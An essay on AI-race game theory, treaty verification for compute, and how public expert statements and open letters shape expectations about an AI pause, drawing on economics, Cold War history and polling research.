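The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin explained in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) why people give public announcements more weight than their accuracy deserves. In their model, everyone wants their actions to match both the facts and what others do. Each person has some private information and hears one public announcement. From the announcement, they learn something about the facts and also what everyone else has heard.

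Let *α* be the precision of the announcement, *β* the precision of each person's private information, and *r* the importance that people attach to matching one another, from 0 to 1. The weight that they give the announcement is

*α* / (*α* + (1 − *r*)*β*).

If the two sources are equally precise and nobody cares about matching, people give the announcement half the weight, as they should. If they care equally about the facts and about matching, they give it two-thirds. At *r* = 0.9 they give it 91%, even though it is no more accurate than what each person already knew, so an error in it can mislead everyone at once.

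Suppose a famous scientist tells a newspaper that an AI treaty is hopeless. American diplomats may know more about China's intentions than the scientist does, but they also know that Chinese officials have seen the article and know the Americans have seen it too. The same opinion in a confidential memo would have less effect. The article changes what the governments expect of each other only if each thinks the other cares what scientists say. Public statements of hope get the same extra weight, whether or not they are accurate.

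### Which game is the AI race?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first well-known model of an AI race, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can skimp on safety to move faster. More teams and more enmity between them can raise the risk of disaster. The abstract reports that, surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities also raises it. This complicates the case for inspections, since a team that learns it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Inspectors might do better to report whether a rival is keeping the agreement without revealing how close it is to success.

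Later writers mostly found more room for cooperation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name five conditions that help: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. These correspond closely to the numbers in the stag hunt. Trust is *p*, the shared upside is the 4 each side gets when both hold back, and the shared downside is the 2 each gets when both race. Exposure is how badly a side does if it alone holds back, and advantage is how well it does if it alone races. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting people who overestimate how much developers' interests conflict, and making the corrected view common knowledge.

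Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it risks both war between great powers and loss of control over the AI. States that put survival first should want to avoid both, so Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, their term for a stag hunt.

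Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, worked out where one game turns into the other. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the careful one has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

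(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and otherwise it is a coordination game with the same two stable outcomes as the stag hunt.

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating against a careful rival. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 30%, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Winning is worth 8 units more than losing, so the gain is 20% of 8, or 1.6. If the harm from the danger, *c*, is less than 1.6, both countries accelerate whatever they expect. If it is greater, restraint is the better choice when *p* is above 1.6/*c*. A country needs 80% confidence that its rival will be careful when the harm is 2, but only 10% when it is 16.

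In a second version, the two countries invest round after round until AGI arrives, earning smaller returns from ordinary AI progress along the way. Restraint can then hold even when the prize for racing outweighs the danger, but only if careful development yields higher returns in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. A later RAND paper, Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

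The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) argues that whether the race is a stag hunt depends on the chance of doom, meaning that the winner loses control of its AI. If winning has a value of *W* and doom has a value of −*D*, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post replies to Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%." Under this formula, Ash's figure would be right only if doom were no worse than winning is good.

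The post concludes that a treaty is feasible, in the game-theoretic sense, anywhere above the line, but just above it a treaty is extremely fragile. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and the chance of doom is barely over 10%, pausing is the better choice only for a country that is almost certain its rival will pause too. At 20%, the country needs to be about 44% confident. The confidence needed also depends on how bad each side thinks losing would be. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, and correctly notes that changing this assumption never turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But if a government thinks that losing to China would be as bad as doom, the confidence it needs at a 20% risk rises from 44% to 80%.

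Some readers of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected to its ratio between the loss from doom and the gain from victory. One suggested that the gain might be as large as the loss for someone who hopes to shape the whole future, or for an aging leader who expects superintelligence to cure death. The author replied that government officials don't think about life extension when making decisions about AI, although the heads of AI companies might.

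Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues build the most detailed of these models in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). They assume that a country that races to superintelligence and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of it. They measure the harm from that catastrophe, *C*, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they let *C* exceed 1, so a catastrophe can do more harm than a safe victory does good. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on the paper, argues that uncontrolled superintelligence, unlike a missile, threatens its developer as much as the rival.

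Their equations give a range of *C* in which expectations matter. When two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, both countries race if *C* is below about 1.6. If it is above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Between those values, each will pause if it expects the other to, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. When one country is well ahead, there is also a world of Subversion, in which the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races to overtake it. In that world, the leader would be wrong to be optimistic about coordination.

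The upper limit depends on this model's questionable assumption that a country that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, slowly and safely, so pausing alone makes a catastrophe less likely. Abraham and colleagues assume instead that one reckless country is enough to inflict the full harm on both. In their model, restraint is never worthwhile against a rival who is sure to race, so expectations matter however great the danger.

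The models differ mainly in how large they assume the expected damage from losing control is, compared with what a country gains by racing alone. If the damage is smaller than the gain, the pessimists are right and their pessimism is harmless. If it is slightly larger, a treaty is possible but needs a great deal of trust, and a discouraging expert could do the most harm in this case. If it is many times larger, even a fairly suspicious government should restrain itself.

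The answer depends on how much harm leaders believe a race would do. *The Selfish Moratorium* concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. They also warn that China, which does not yet seem bent on racing to build it, may feel compelled to join in if talk of a race takes hold.

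Researchers can therefore influence a government through its estimate of the danger or its confidence in the rival's restraint, and the two can have opposite effects. In the RAND example, racing alone gains a country 1.6. An official who rates the danger at 2 needs to be 80% confident that the rival will hold back before choosing restraint, so one who is only 60% confident will race. Suppose a researcher persuades this official that the danger is twice as great, but also that the rival probably can't be trusted, which lowers the official's confidence to 50%. The official now needs only 40% confidence, so restraint has become the better choice despite the researcher's pessimism about the rival.

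## Which obstacles to an AI agreement depend on what people expect?

If Washington and Beijing each became confident tomorrow that the other wanted a deal on AI, their views of each other would change at once, because those views consist of expectations. The tools for checking compliance would improve only after years of work. The money and military power that come from being ahead would be as attractive as before, and researchers would keep finding ways to train the same AI with fewer chips. Pessimists cite all of these obstacles, so how much of their case is self-fulfilling depends on how much each obstacle matters.

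### How each side sees the other

The political scientist Alexander Wendt made the general argument in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992). He argued that the lack of a world government doesn't settle whether two states are enemies or friends. Many of his colleagues thought it made states rivals, because nothing protected them from one another. Wendt noted that the United States saw British missiles differently from Soviet ones. In his account, states learn whether they are enemies or friends from how they treat each other. One state makes a move, the other guesses what it meant and responds, and after enough rounds each has a fixed idea of the other and of its own interests.

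Wendt went further than Jervis, whose hunters know from the start how much they value a stag. If Wendt is right, a government that has learned to see its rival as an enemy will also care more about beating it, which could turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. He admitted that a single aggressive state can force the rest to arm, and that rivalry is hard to unlearn because each side interprets the other's new moves based on past ones.

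Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) similarly warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that an AI race, and even talk of one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could increase the risk of conflict. They accepted that the talk had a basis in fact, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues quote, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh draws the stronger conclusion that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors."

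His evidence about China comes mainly from official plans and budgets. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article by one of his co-authors, reports that the AI+ Initiative, the Chinese government's fullest statement of its AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The initiative focuses on bringing AI into ordinary industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI but includes no commitment to any of them. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would need. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

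In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke add that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also see strong Chinese interest in cooperating on AI risks.

American intentions are easier to document because Americans state them publicly. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies getting there first. Some of this talk has served commercial interests. According to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions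 in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. But the US government has not acted as if it were in a race for survival either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and now allows some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China.

Other writers take the race more seriously. In ChinaTalk's dialogue *An anon asks the question*, a believer in the race points out that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, stressed the development of AGI in spring 2023. A skeptic answers that the Chinese term can also mean something closer to "general-purpose AI." *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Chinese plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI and robotics, and reports that Chinese AI leaders had been warned against traveling to the United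 States. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes the superpower race as real and barely controlled. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, but that China's policymakers and its AI industry as a whole care more about other goals.

This evidence shows no crash program for AGI in China as of the first half of 2026. There could be a secret one, though a project of that size would be hard to hide. The evidence also doesn't show what Beijing would do if AGI looked close. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh himself finds it plausible that the leading country could at some point make its advantage permanent. Chinese leaders who came to believe this would have a reason to race, whatever Americans had said about them.

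A rival that isn't racing is easier to trust but may be harder to interest in a treaty. Officials who think AGI is decades away have little reason to let foreign inspectors into their data centers to prevent it.

Several articles, including Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, call the race story self-fulfilling, but there is little direct evidence that American rhetoric has changed Chinese policy. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained about the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. The participant said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This fits Wendt's account well, but it is only one anecdote. The Cold War offers a fuller example.

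### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles within about five years. Democrats, including Senator John F. Kennedy, accused President Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap." The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages.

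Khrushchev was bluffing about the size of the Soviet missile force. By the usual count, the Soviet Union had four launch pads for long-range missiles in 1961, when the United States already had several times as many missiles. Spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 the official American estimate of Soviet launchers had fallen to between 10 and 25.

The United States went ahead with its build-up anyway. Kennedy sped up the Polaris submarine and Minuteman missile programs soon after he took office, and by 1967 the country had 1,000 Minutemen on land and 656 Polaris missiles at sea. The build-up created a real missile gap in America's favor, which Khrushchev tried to narrow in 1962 by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba. His successors built long-range missiles until, around 1970, the Soviet Union had more of them than the United States.

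The forecast that the Soviet Union would lead in long-range missiles in the early 1960s did not come true. It rested on the belief that the Soviets were racing to build these missiles, which was false in 1960 but had become true by the end of the decade.

Historians disagree about how much of this the false belief caused. Eisenhower doubted there was a gap, but both Polaris and Minuteman began under him. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that no gap existed, yet the administration kept enlarging the force. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) attributes the force's final size largely to bargaining among the White House, the Pentagon, the Air Force and Congress. Christopher Preble's *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004) argues that the issue suited Kennedy's wider case for military spending, which Kennedy also favored for economic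 reasons. The humiliation in Cuba and the demands of the armed forces gave the Soviets reasons to build more weapons regardless of what Americans had believed in 1957.

Biggs's test requires knowing what both countries would have built without the scare. They probably would have built somewhat less, or more slowly, but nobody can say by how much. The better-supported lesson is that a mistake can gain political backing before anyone corrects it. By the time the photographs corrected the error, Kennedy had campaigned on it and won, and the Air Force had plans to defend. An American AGI project that started because of a mistake about China would likewise have contractors and supporters in Congress by the time anyone found the mistake.

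### Checking what a rival is training

Satellites could find missile launch sites because they are large and stay in one place, and the same is true of the largest AI data centers. In his 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher points out that one H100 chip draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a medium-sized or large town. Companies also like to advertise such sites. Inspectors could therefore start with a list of large data centers, and intelligence agencies already have most of that list.

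They would also have to count new chips. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes key machines that TSMC uses. Scher guesses that about three factories worldwide produce the essential part. Inspectors at those factories could record every chip that leaves and track it to a monitored site.

Small clusters are much harder to find. Scher hopes that most owners would obey a law to register their chips, and that police and whistleblowers would catch many of the rest. But the United States would also have to be sure that the Chinese police were enforcing the law, which he concedes is difficult.

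Once they have found the chips, inspectors have to learn what the chips are doing. A treaty might allow companies to go on running finished models for their customers, which engineers call inference, while it forbids the training of more capable ones. Scher describes three ways to tell the two apart:

- The chip itself could report its work. This would give the most detail, but the country under inspection owns the chip and could tamper with it, and today's chips are not secure against a government that does so.
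- Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of, say, 64 chips. In a large training run, the groups must constantly exchange what they have learned, so slow connections cripple it. Inference hardly needs them. The method would fail if developers learned to train well over slow connections.
- The owner could declare what the chips computed, and inspectors could repeat a small sample elsewhere to see whether the results match.

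Scher called all of this early-stage research in August 2025 and counted only three big papers on the subject, one of them his own.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is designed around these limits. It would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips until the chips' built-in reporting is reliable. Its ceiling of 10²⁴ operations for a training run is below what some existing models needed, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴, so companies could not legally repeat some training runs they have already done. It would let owners keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored because so few chips provide little computing power. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in training. Running nonstop at half that speed, 16 of them would reach 10²² operations, where monitoring starts, in about two weeks, but would need four years to reach the ceiling.

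The draft would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence, but its checks are weakest there. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. They propose to monitor these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, but ideas can't be detected by their electricity use. They also concede that inspections could leak secrets, and that detection does nothing to stop a country that breaks the agreement openly. Because the draft allows existing chips to be kept, such a country might build superintelligence before the others could react. The remedies range from sanctions to unspecified means of disrupting the project.

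The lack of verification tools depends largely on what people expect, while the size of a data center and the small number of chip factories do not. A chip that could prove to a hostile government what it had been computing would take years of expensive engineering, and a manufacturer has little reason to pay for that unless it expects a treaty or a law to create demand. Officials who think a treaty is hopeless won't fund the work either. When a crisis comes, they will find no tools ready, which will look like proof that verification was never feasible. Pessimism could therefore be self-fulfilling even if each government understood the other accurately.

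If people were more hopeful about an agreement, they would build the tools sooner, but the tools might still not work, and they would still have to satisfy suspicious people. Scher and colleagues reject a scheme in which countries hand over their chips voluntarily, because China and America would each assume that the other was hiding some.

### What hope would leave in place

Trusting a rival doesn't make it less useful to be ahead in AI. Scher compares AI with the industry restricted by the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion at the time, while Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion in 2025. These figures exaggerate the difference because they set a year's sales against the value of a whole company. Scher himself estimates that the AI industry is roughly thirty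 times larger, which would still mean asking people to give up a lot of money.

The military gains are harder to estimate. Amadori and colleagues describe the view that self-improving AI would widen a small lead until nobody could close it, then give the leader cyberweapons, drone swarms and missile defenses good enough to disarm a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such attacks, and others who expect spies to copy any breakthrough quickly. An article in Lawfare likewise argues that knowledge about AI leaks and rivals copy it rapidly, and that AI competition has no fixed endpoint because militaries keep accumulating dangerous capabilities. If the doubters are right, a country gains less by racing alone and a treaty is easier to reach. But goodwill on either side can't resolve this dispute, because it is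 about technology.

These gains also help the race story persist. Companies that profit from building AI have used the threat from China to argue against regulation and for government contracts. In 2024, for example, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that a state bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI." Some of the people who make such claims believe them, but a mistaken view of China will be harder to correct while people profit from it.

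Progress in algorithms could also bring dangerous models under the draft's ceiling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations to train today. After a little over four years at that rate, training it would take fewer than 10²⁴ operations, which is below the ceiling. If the number fell by a factor of six each year, it would drop below the ceiling in about two and a half years.

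The same arithmetic applies to hidden chips. Sixteen H100s are harmless enough now, but to keep the risk constant, inspectors would have to lower the limit to about five after one year and two after the second. After three years a single chip would be too many, and eventually the authorities would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

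Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually put superintelligence within reach of widely available hardware. This is why they want to ban research, although they say restricting research is normally a bad idea. Governments that are hopeful about coordination might be more willing to agree to a ban, and they would probably spend less on research if they stopped racing. But they still couldn't be sure that nobody was working on a better algorithm in private.

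### How much of the pessimists' case survives

If both governments became hopeful overnight, and their hope was justified, the argument that the other side will never agree would disappear. Talks could open, and the two countries could quickly exchange lists of their large data centers and put inspectors in the chip factories. They could begin with transparency measures and add limits later, as Scher and colleagues suggest. American companies would lose their best excuse for racing, but they would still compete with one another, and antitrust law would limit what they could promise each other.

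Governments that became hopeful about an agreement would still face the obstacles that don't depend on expectations. They could not yet prove what a chip was computing without letting foreign inspectors near it, could not reliably find small clusters of chips, and would have only weak ways to detect forbidden research. Each government would still gain from cheating, and the checks would become less effective every year.

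Most of the pessimists' case against a strict halt lasting decades would therefore still hold, because such a halt depends on the research ban and on finding small clusters. Much less of their case against a few years' limit on the largest training runs would hold. The chips for such runs are hard to hide, and better algorithms would have less time to undermine the limit. Distrust is a larger share of the obstacles to this more modest agreement, so discouraging talk can harm it more.

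One obstacle can also make another worse over time. If false pessimism about China delays an agreement by three years, and algorithms improve at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer will by then need only one twenty-seventh as much computing power to train a given model. By the time governments corrected their mistake, the technology would be much harder to inspect.

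## Do experts hide their views, and what do open letters reveal?

Leahy and Gabe accused AI safety researchers of, among other things, privately favoring a halt while publicly backing something milder. If enough experts do this, each will underestimate how many colleagues agree, and a government that asks them for advice will conclude that hardly anyone wants a halt. Research on riots and climate polls shows how such mistakes arise and what a public letter can do about them.

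### Private and public preferences

The economist Timur Kuran named this behavior preference falsification. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines it as choosing "a public preference that differs from one's private preference." The private preference is the one a person would express without social pressure. A researcher falsifies her preference if she wants a treaty but, afraid of looking naive, tells a conference that voluntary standards would be better.

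Kuran's term "preference falsification" applies to what people say they want, and doubt about a treaty is a forecast. A researcher who sincerely says that she wants a treaty but that it will never happen is therefore not falsifying her preferences. She would be if she used the forecast to avoid admitting that she wanted a treaty. Her listeners can't easily tell which she is doing, so the accusation is hard to prove and equally hard to answer.

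Kuran used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. People hid their dislike of the communist governments, so the governments looked far more secure than they were, even to those who hated them. Once enough people lost their fear, opposition grew very quickly. The theory is easier to apply after a revolution than before one, because hidden opposition and real contentment look the same until somebody protests.

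Asking people directly whether they hide their views helps only a little. Econlib reports that researchers at Northwestern University interviewed 1,452 students confidentially, and 88% said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically. The researchers asked whether students had *ever* done this, so doing it once counted as a yes. One reader of the post wondered whether the students' answers might themselves be preference falsification.

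When many people hide their views, the result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others think. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the game theorist Michael Chwe cites a 1972 American survey in which 15% of white people favored racial segregation, but 72% believed that most white people in their area did. One side's silence is enough to cause this, even if nobody lies.

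### A hundred people in a square

It may take very little to keep a willing group silent, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In his example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins in, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

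If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter noted that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical. He warned against inferring what individuals want from what their group does.

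The same arithmetic applies to researchers who would sign a call for a pause if enough colleagues signed first. The table shows how many would be willing to sign at each stage.

| Signatures so far | Willing to sign, original group | Willing to sign, altered group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |

The altered group stops at one signature. If a second person signed, everyone else would follow, so one and 100 signatures are both stable outcomes, much like racing and restraint in the stag hunt. A journalist who saw the single name would probably report that 99 researchers opposed the pause, even though all of them would have signed a list that already had enough names.

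Whether anyone is willing to go first can matter more than how willing people are on average. If a hundred researchers will each act only after one other person has, none of them will act, even though their average threshold of 1 is far below the original crowd's 49.5.

Public pessimism could stall an open letter. A researcher who hears a respected colleague call a pause hopeless may wait for two signatures instead of one. In most groups this would change nothing, because somebody else would be ready to sign second. Real groups are also less fragile than the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in people's behavior makes the outcome depend less on having somebody ready at each step, since somebody who signs on impulse can prompt others to sign.

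### Why a signature does more than a poll

Unlike Granovetter's rioters, who can see how many others have joined, researchers can't see what their colleagues think, and even telling them may not be enough. Chwe explains why with an example in which two co-workers are at opposite ends of a packed bus and a friend on the sidewalk shouts to both of them to come for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does, so each has to know that the other heard the shout, that the other knows they heard it, and so on. If they make eye contact, the shout becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

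Whether a message becomes common knowledge can depend on how people receive it. During the 1996 Republican primary, a firm working for Bob Dole telephoned more than 10,000 Iowa voters to attack a rival's tax plan. A spokesperson defended the calls by saying they matched Dole's television commercials. But television viewers know that others are watching, while someone who answers the telephone has little idea who else got a call. Chwe also describes how an attempt to raise the price of bread in Egypt in 1977 led to riots. The government later shrank the loaves gradually, so that people might notice the change without knowing whether anyone else had.

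An experiment in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* tested this with a game much like the stag hunt. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work together for a potentially larger one, which they received only if their partner made the same choice. More of them chose to work together when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both than when a messenger told both or when each learned them privately.

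An anonymous poll of experts is more public than a private conversation but less public than an open announcement. In 2022 Grace's group, AI Impacts, surveyed 738 machine-learning researchers. Nearly half put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. Publishing that figure let everyone see how common the worry was. But a nervous young researcher still couldn't learn from it whether the head of her laboratory shared the worry, and no respondent had to defend an answer in public.

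Readers of a signed letter can check whether people they know signed it, and a signatory who later mocks its claims will have to explain the signature. Private candor doesn't have these effects, however common it is. Researchers could admit their fears to one another for years, and each might still think that the admission would shock a wider audience.

### The climate polls

Researchers have measured pluralistic ignorance most thoroughly on climate policy. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 American adults what share of the country supported each of several policies. They compared the guesses with national polls from the same year that used the same survey company and the same policy wording.

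Americans greatly underestimated one another's support for climate policies. In the national polls, 67% supported a tax on fossil fuel companies with the revenue returned through tax breaks, but the average guess was 37%. Support for building wind and solar plants on public land was 80%, but the average guess was 43%. Depending on the question, between 79% and 88% of people guessed too low. Republicans guessed lower than Democrats, but both parties were far off, as were the residents of every state. People did no better when Sparkman and colleagues asked about their home states, which suggests that they do not learn others' politics by living among them.

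The Global Climate Change Survey found the same pattern around the world. In 2021 and 2022, Gallup's interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. They then asked them to guess how many out of 100 people in their country would do so. Worldwide, 69% said they would, while the average guess was 43%. The average guess was too low in every country. An even larger share, 89%, said that their government should do more.

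People who expected more of others to contribute were also more likely to agree to contribute themselves. Each additional percentage point in their guess went with a 0.46-point rise in their own chance of agreeing. If the belief causes the willingness, correcting the 26-point error would raise the share of contributors by about 12 points. But the willingness could instead cause the belief, since people tend to assume that others share their views.

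Attempts to correct the error have had mixed results. *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations* (Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025) reports eight studies with 6,464 participants. Americans in both parties supported policies to protect people not yet born and vastly underestimated how many others did. Telling them the true figures made them more supportive. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* describes less encouraging research on more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. One of the researchers told Carbon Brief that the gap does not come from "ignorance or bias."

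Supporting a policy in a survey takes no money or effort, so that support may be easier to increase than willingness to pay or change habits. The low guesses may also be partly right. Someone who doubts that his neighbors would give up 1% of their income may be predicting what they would do if they actually had to pay, while the surveys mostly record what people tell an interviewer. In a separate American sample, people who said yes to the 1% question gave 43% more to a climate charity than people who said no. The answers are therefore related to actual giving, but donating during a survey is still much easier than paying every month.

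Law and colleagues also suggest that government inaction may cause the misjudgment. People may find it more comfortable to assume the public doesn't want a policy than to admit their political system has failed to deliver it. If this happens with AI, every year without an agreement would lower people's estimates of how many of their fellow citizens want one.

### Do people misjudge support for slowing AI?

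Pollsters have asked people for their own opinions on AI but not, as the climate researchers did, how they think the rest of the country would answer. Without that second question, the polls can't detect pluralistic ignorance. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from that year, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The figure was 64% in one of the most recent polls, summarized in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

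Researchers seem to lean the same way as the public. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. If most of them believed that only a minority felt this way, that would be strong evidence for Leahy and Gabe's view of the field. Adding just one question to the next survey could show whether researchers believe this.

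There is some evidence that people inside AI companies hold back their views. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Fear of an industry blacklist was cited by 42%, and fear of losing company shares by 40%. About 72% said they would support a pause. These figures are weak evidence of hidden support for a treaty, because the question covered concerns about accuracy and capabilities as well as safety, and 28% of the workers reported keeping quiet only once.

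The fears still fit Granovetter's model well. In his example of a riot, the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, and a company can likewise blacklist one critic more easily than a thousand. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing had the protection of numbers, as Hsiao (2026) covered in *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms to slow*.

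### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and governments were to impose it if the developers did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and other AI research could continue.

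More than 1,000 people had signed when the letter became news, and the total eventually passed 30,000. The signers included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian that September that many people had been anxious about AI but hadn't admitted it for fear of looking like Luddites. He was describing preference falsification. By his own account, the letter was partly meant to counter it by making the subject respectable.

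Because the letter made a specific request, signing it revealed a good deal about a person's views, while not signing revealed much less. Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought six months was far too little, while Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. A reader could not have inferred either man's view of the danger from the absence of his name alone.

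The organizers also had trouble with false signatures, which matter because a list creates common knowledge only if readers trust the names on it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had to announce that he had not signed and that he disagreed with the letter.

### Twenty-two words

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a statement only one sentence long. It called for governments and others to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as "a global priority," on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed when it came out on May 30, including Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the three company heads who had not signed in March. Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, executives from Microsoft and Google, and professors at Chinese universities also signed, but none of Meta's leaders did. According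 to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

The Center for AI Safety wrote on the statement's page that people found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told The New York Times that even people in AI wrongly believed only a handful of their colleagues were worried, though many said so in private. In the center's announcement, Hendrycks compared the moment to the years before the atomic bomb and called for the kind of conversations nuclear scientists had then.

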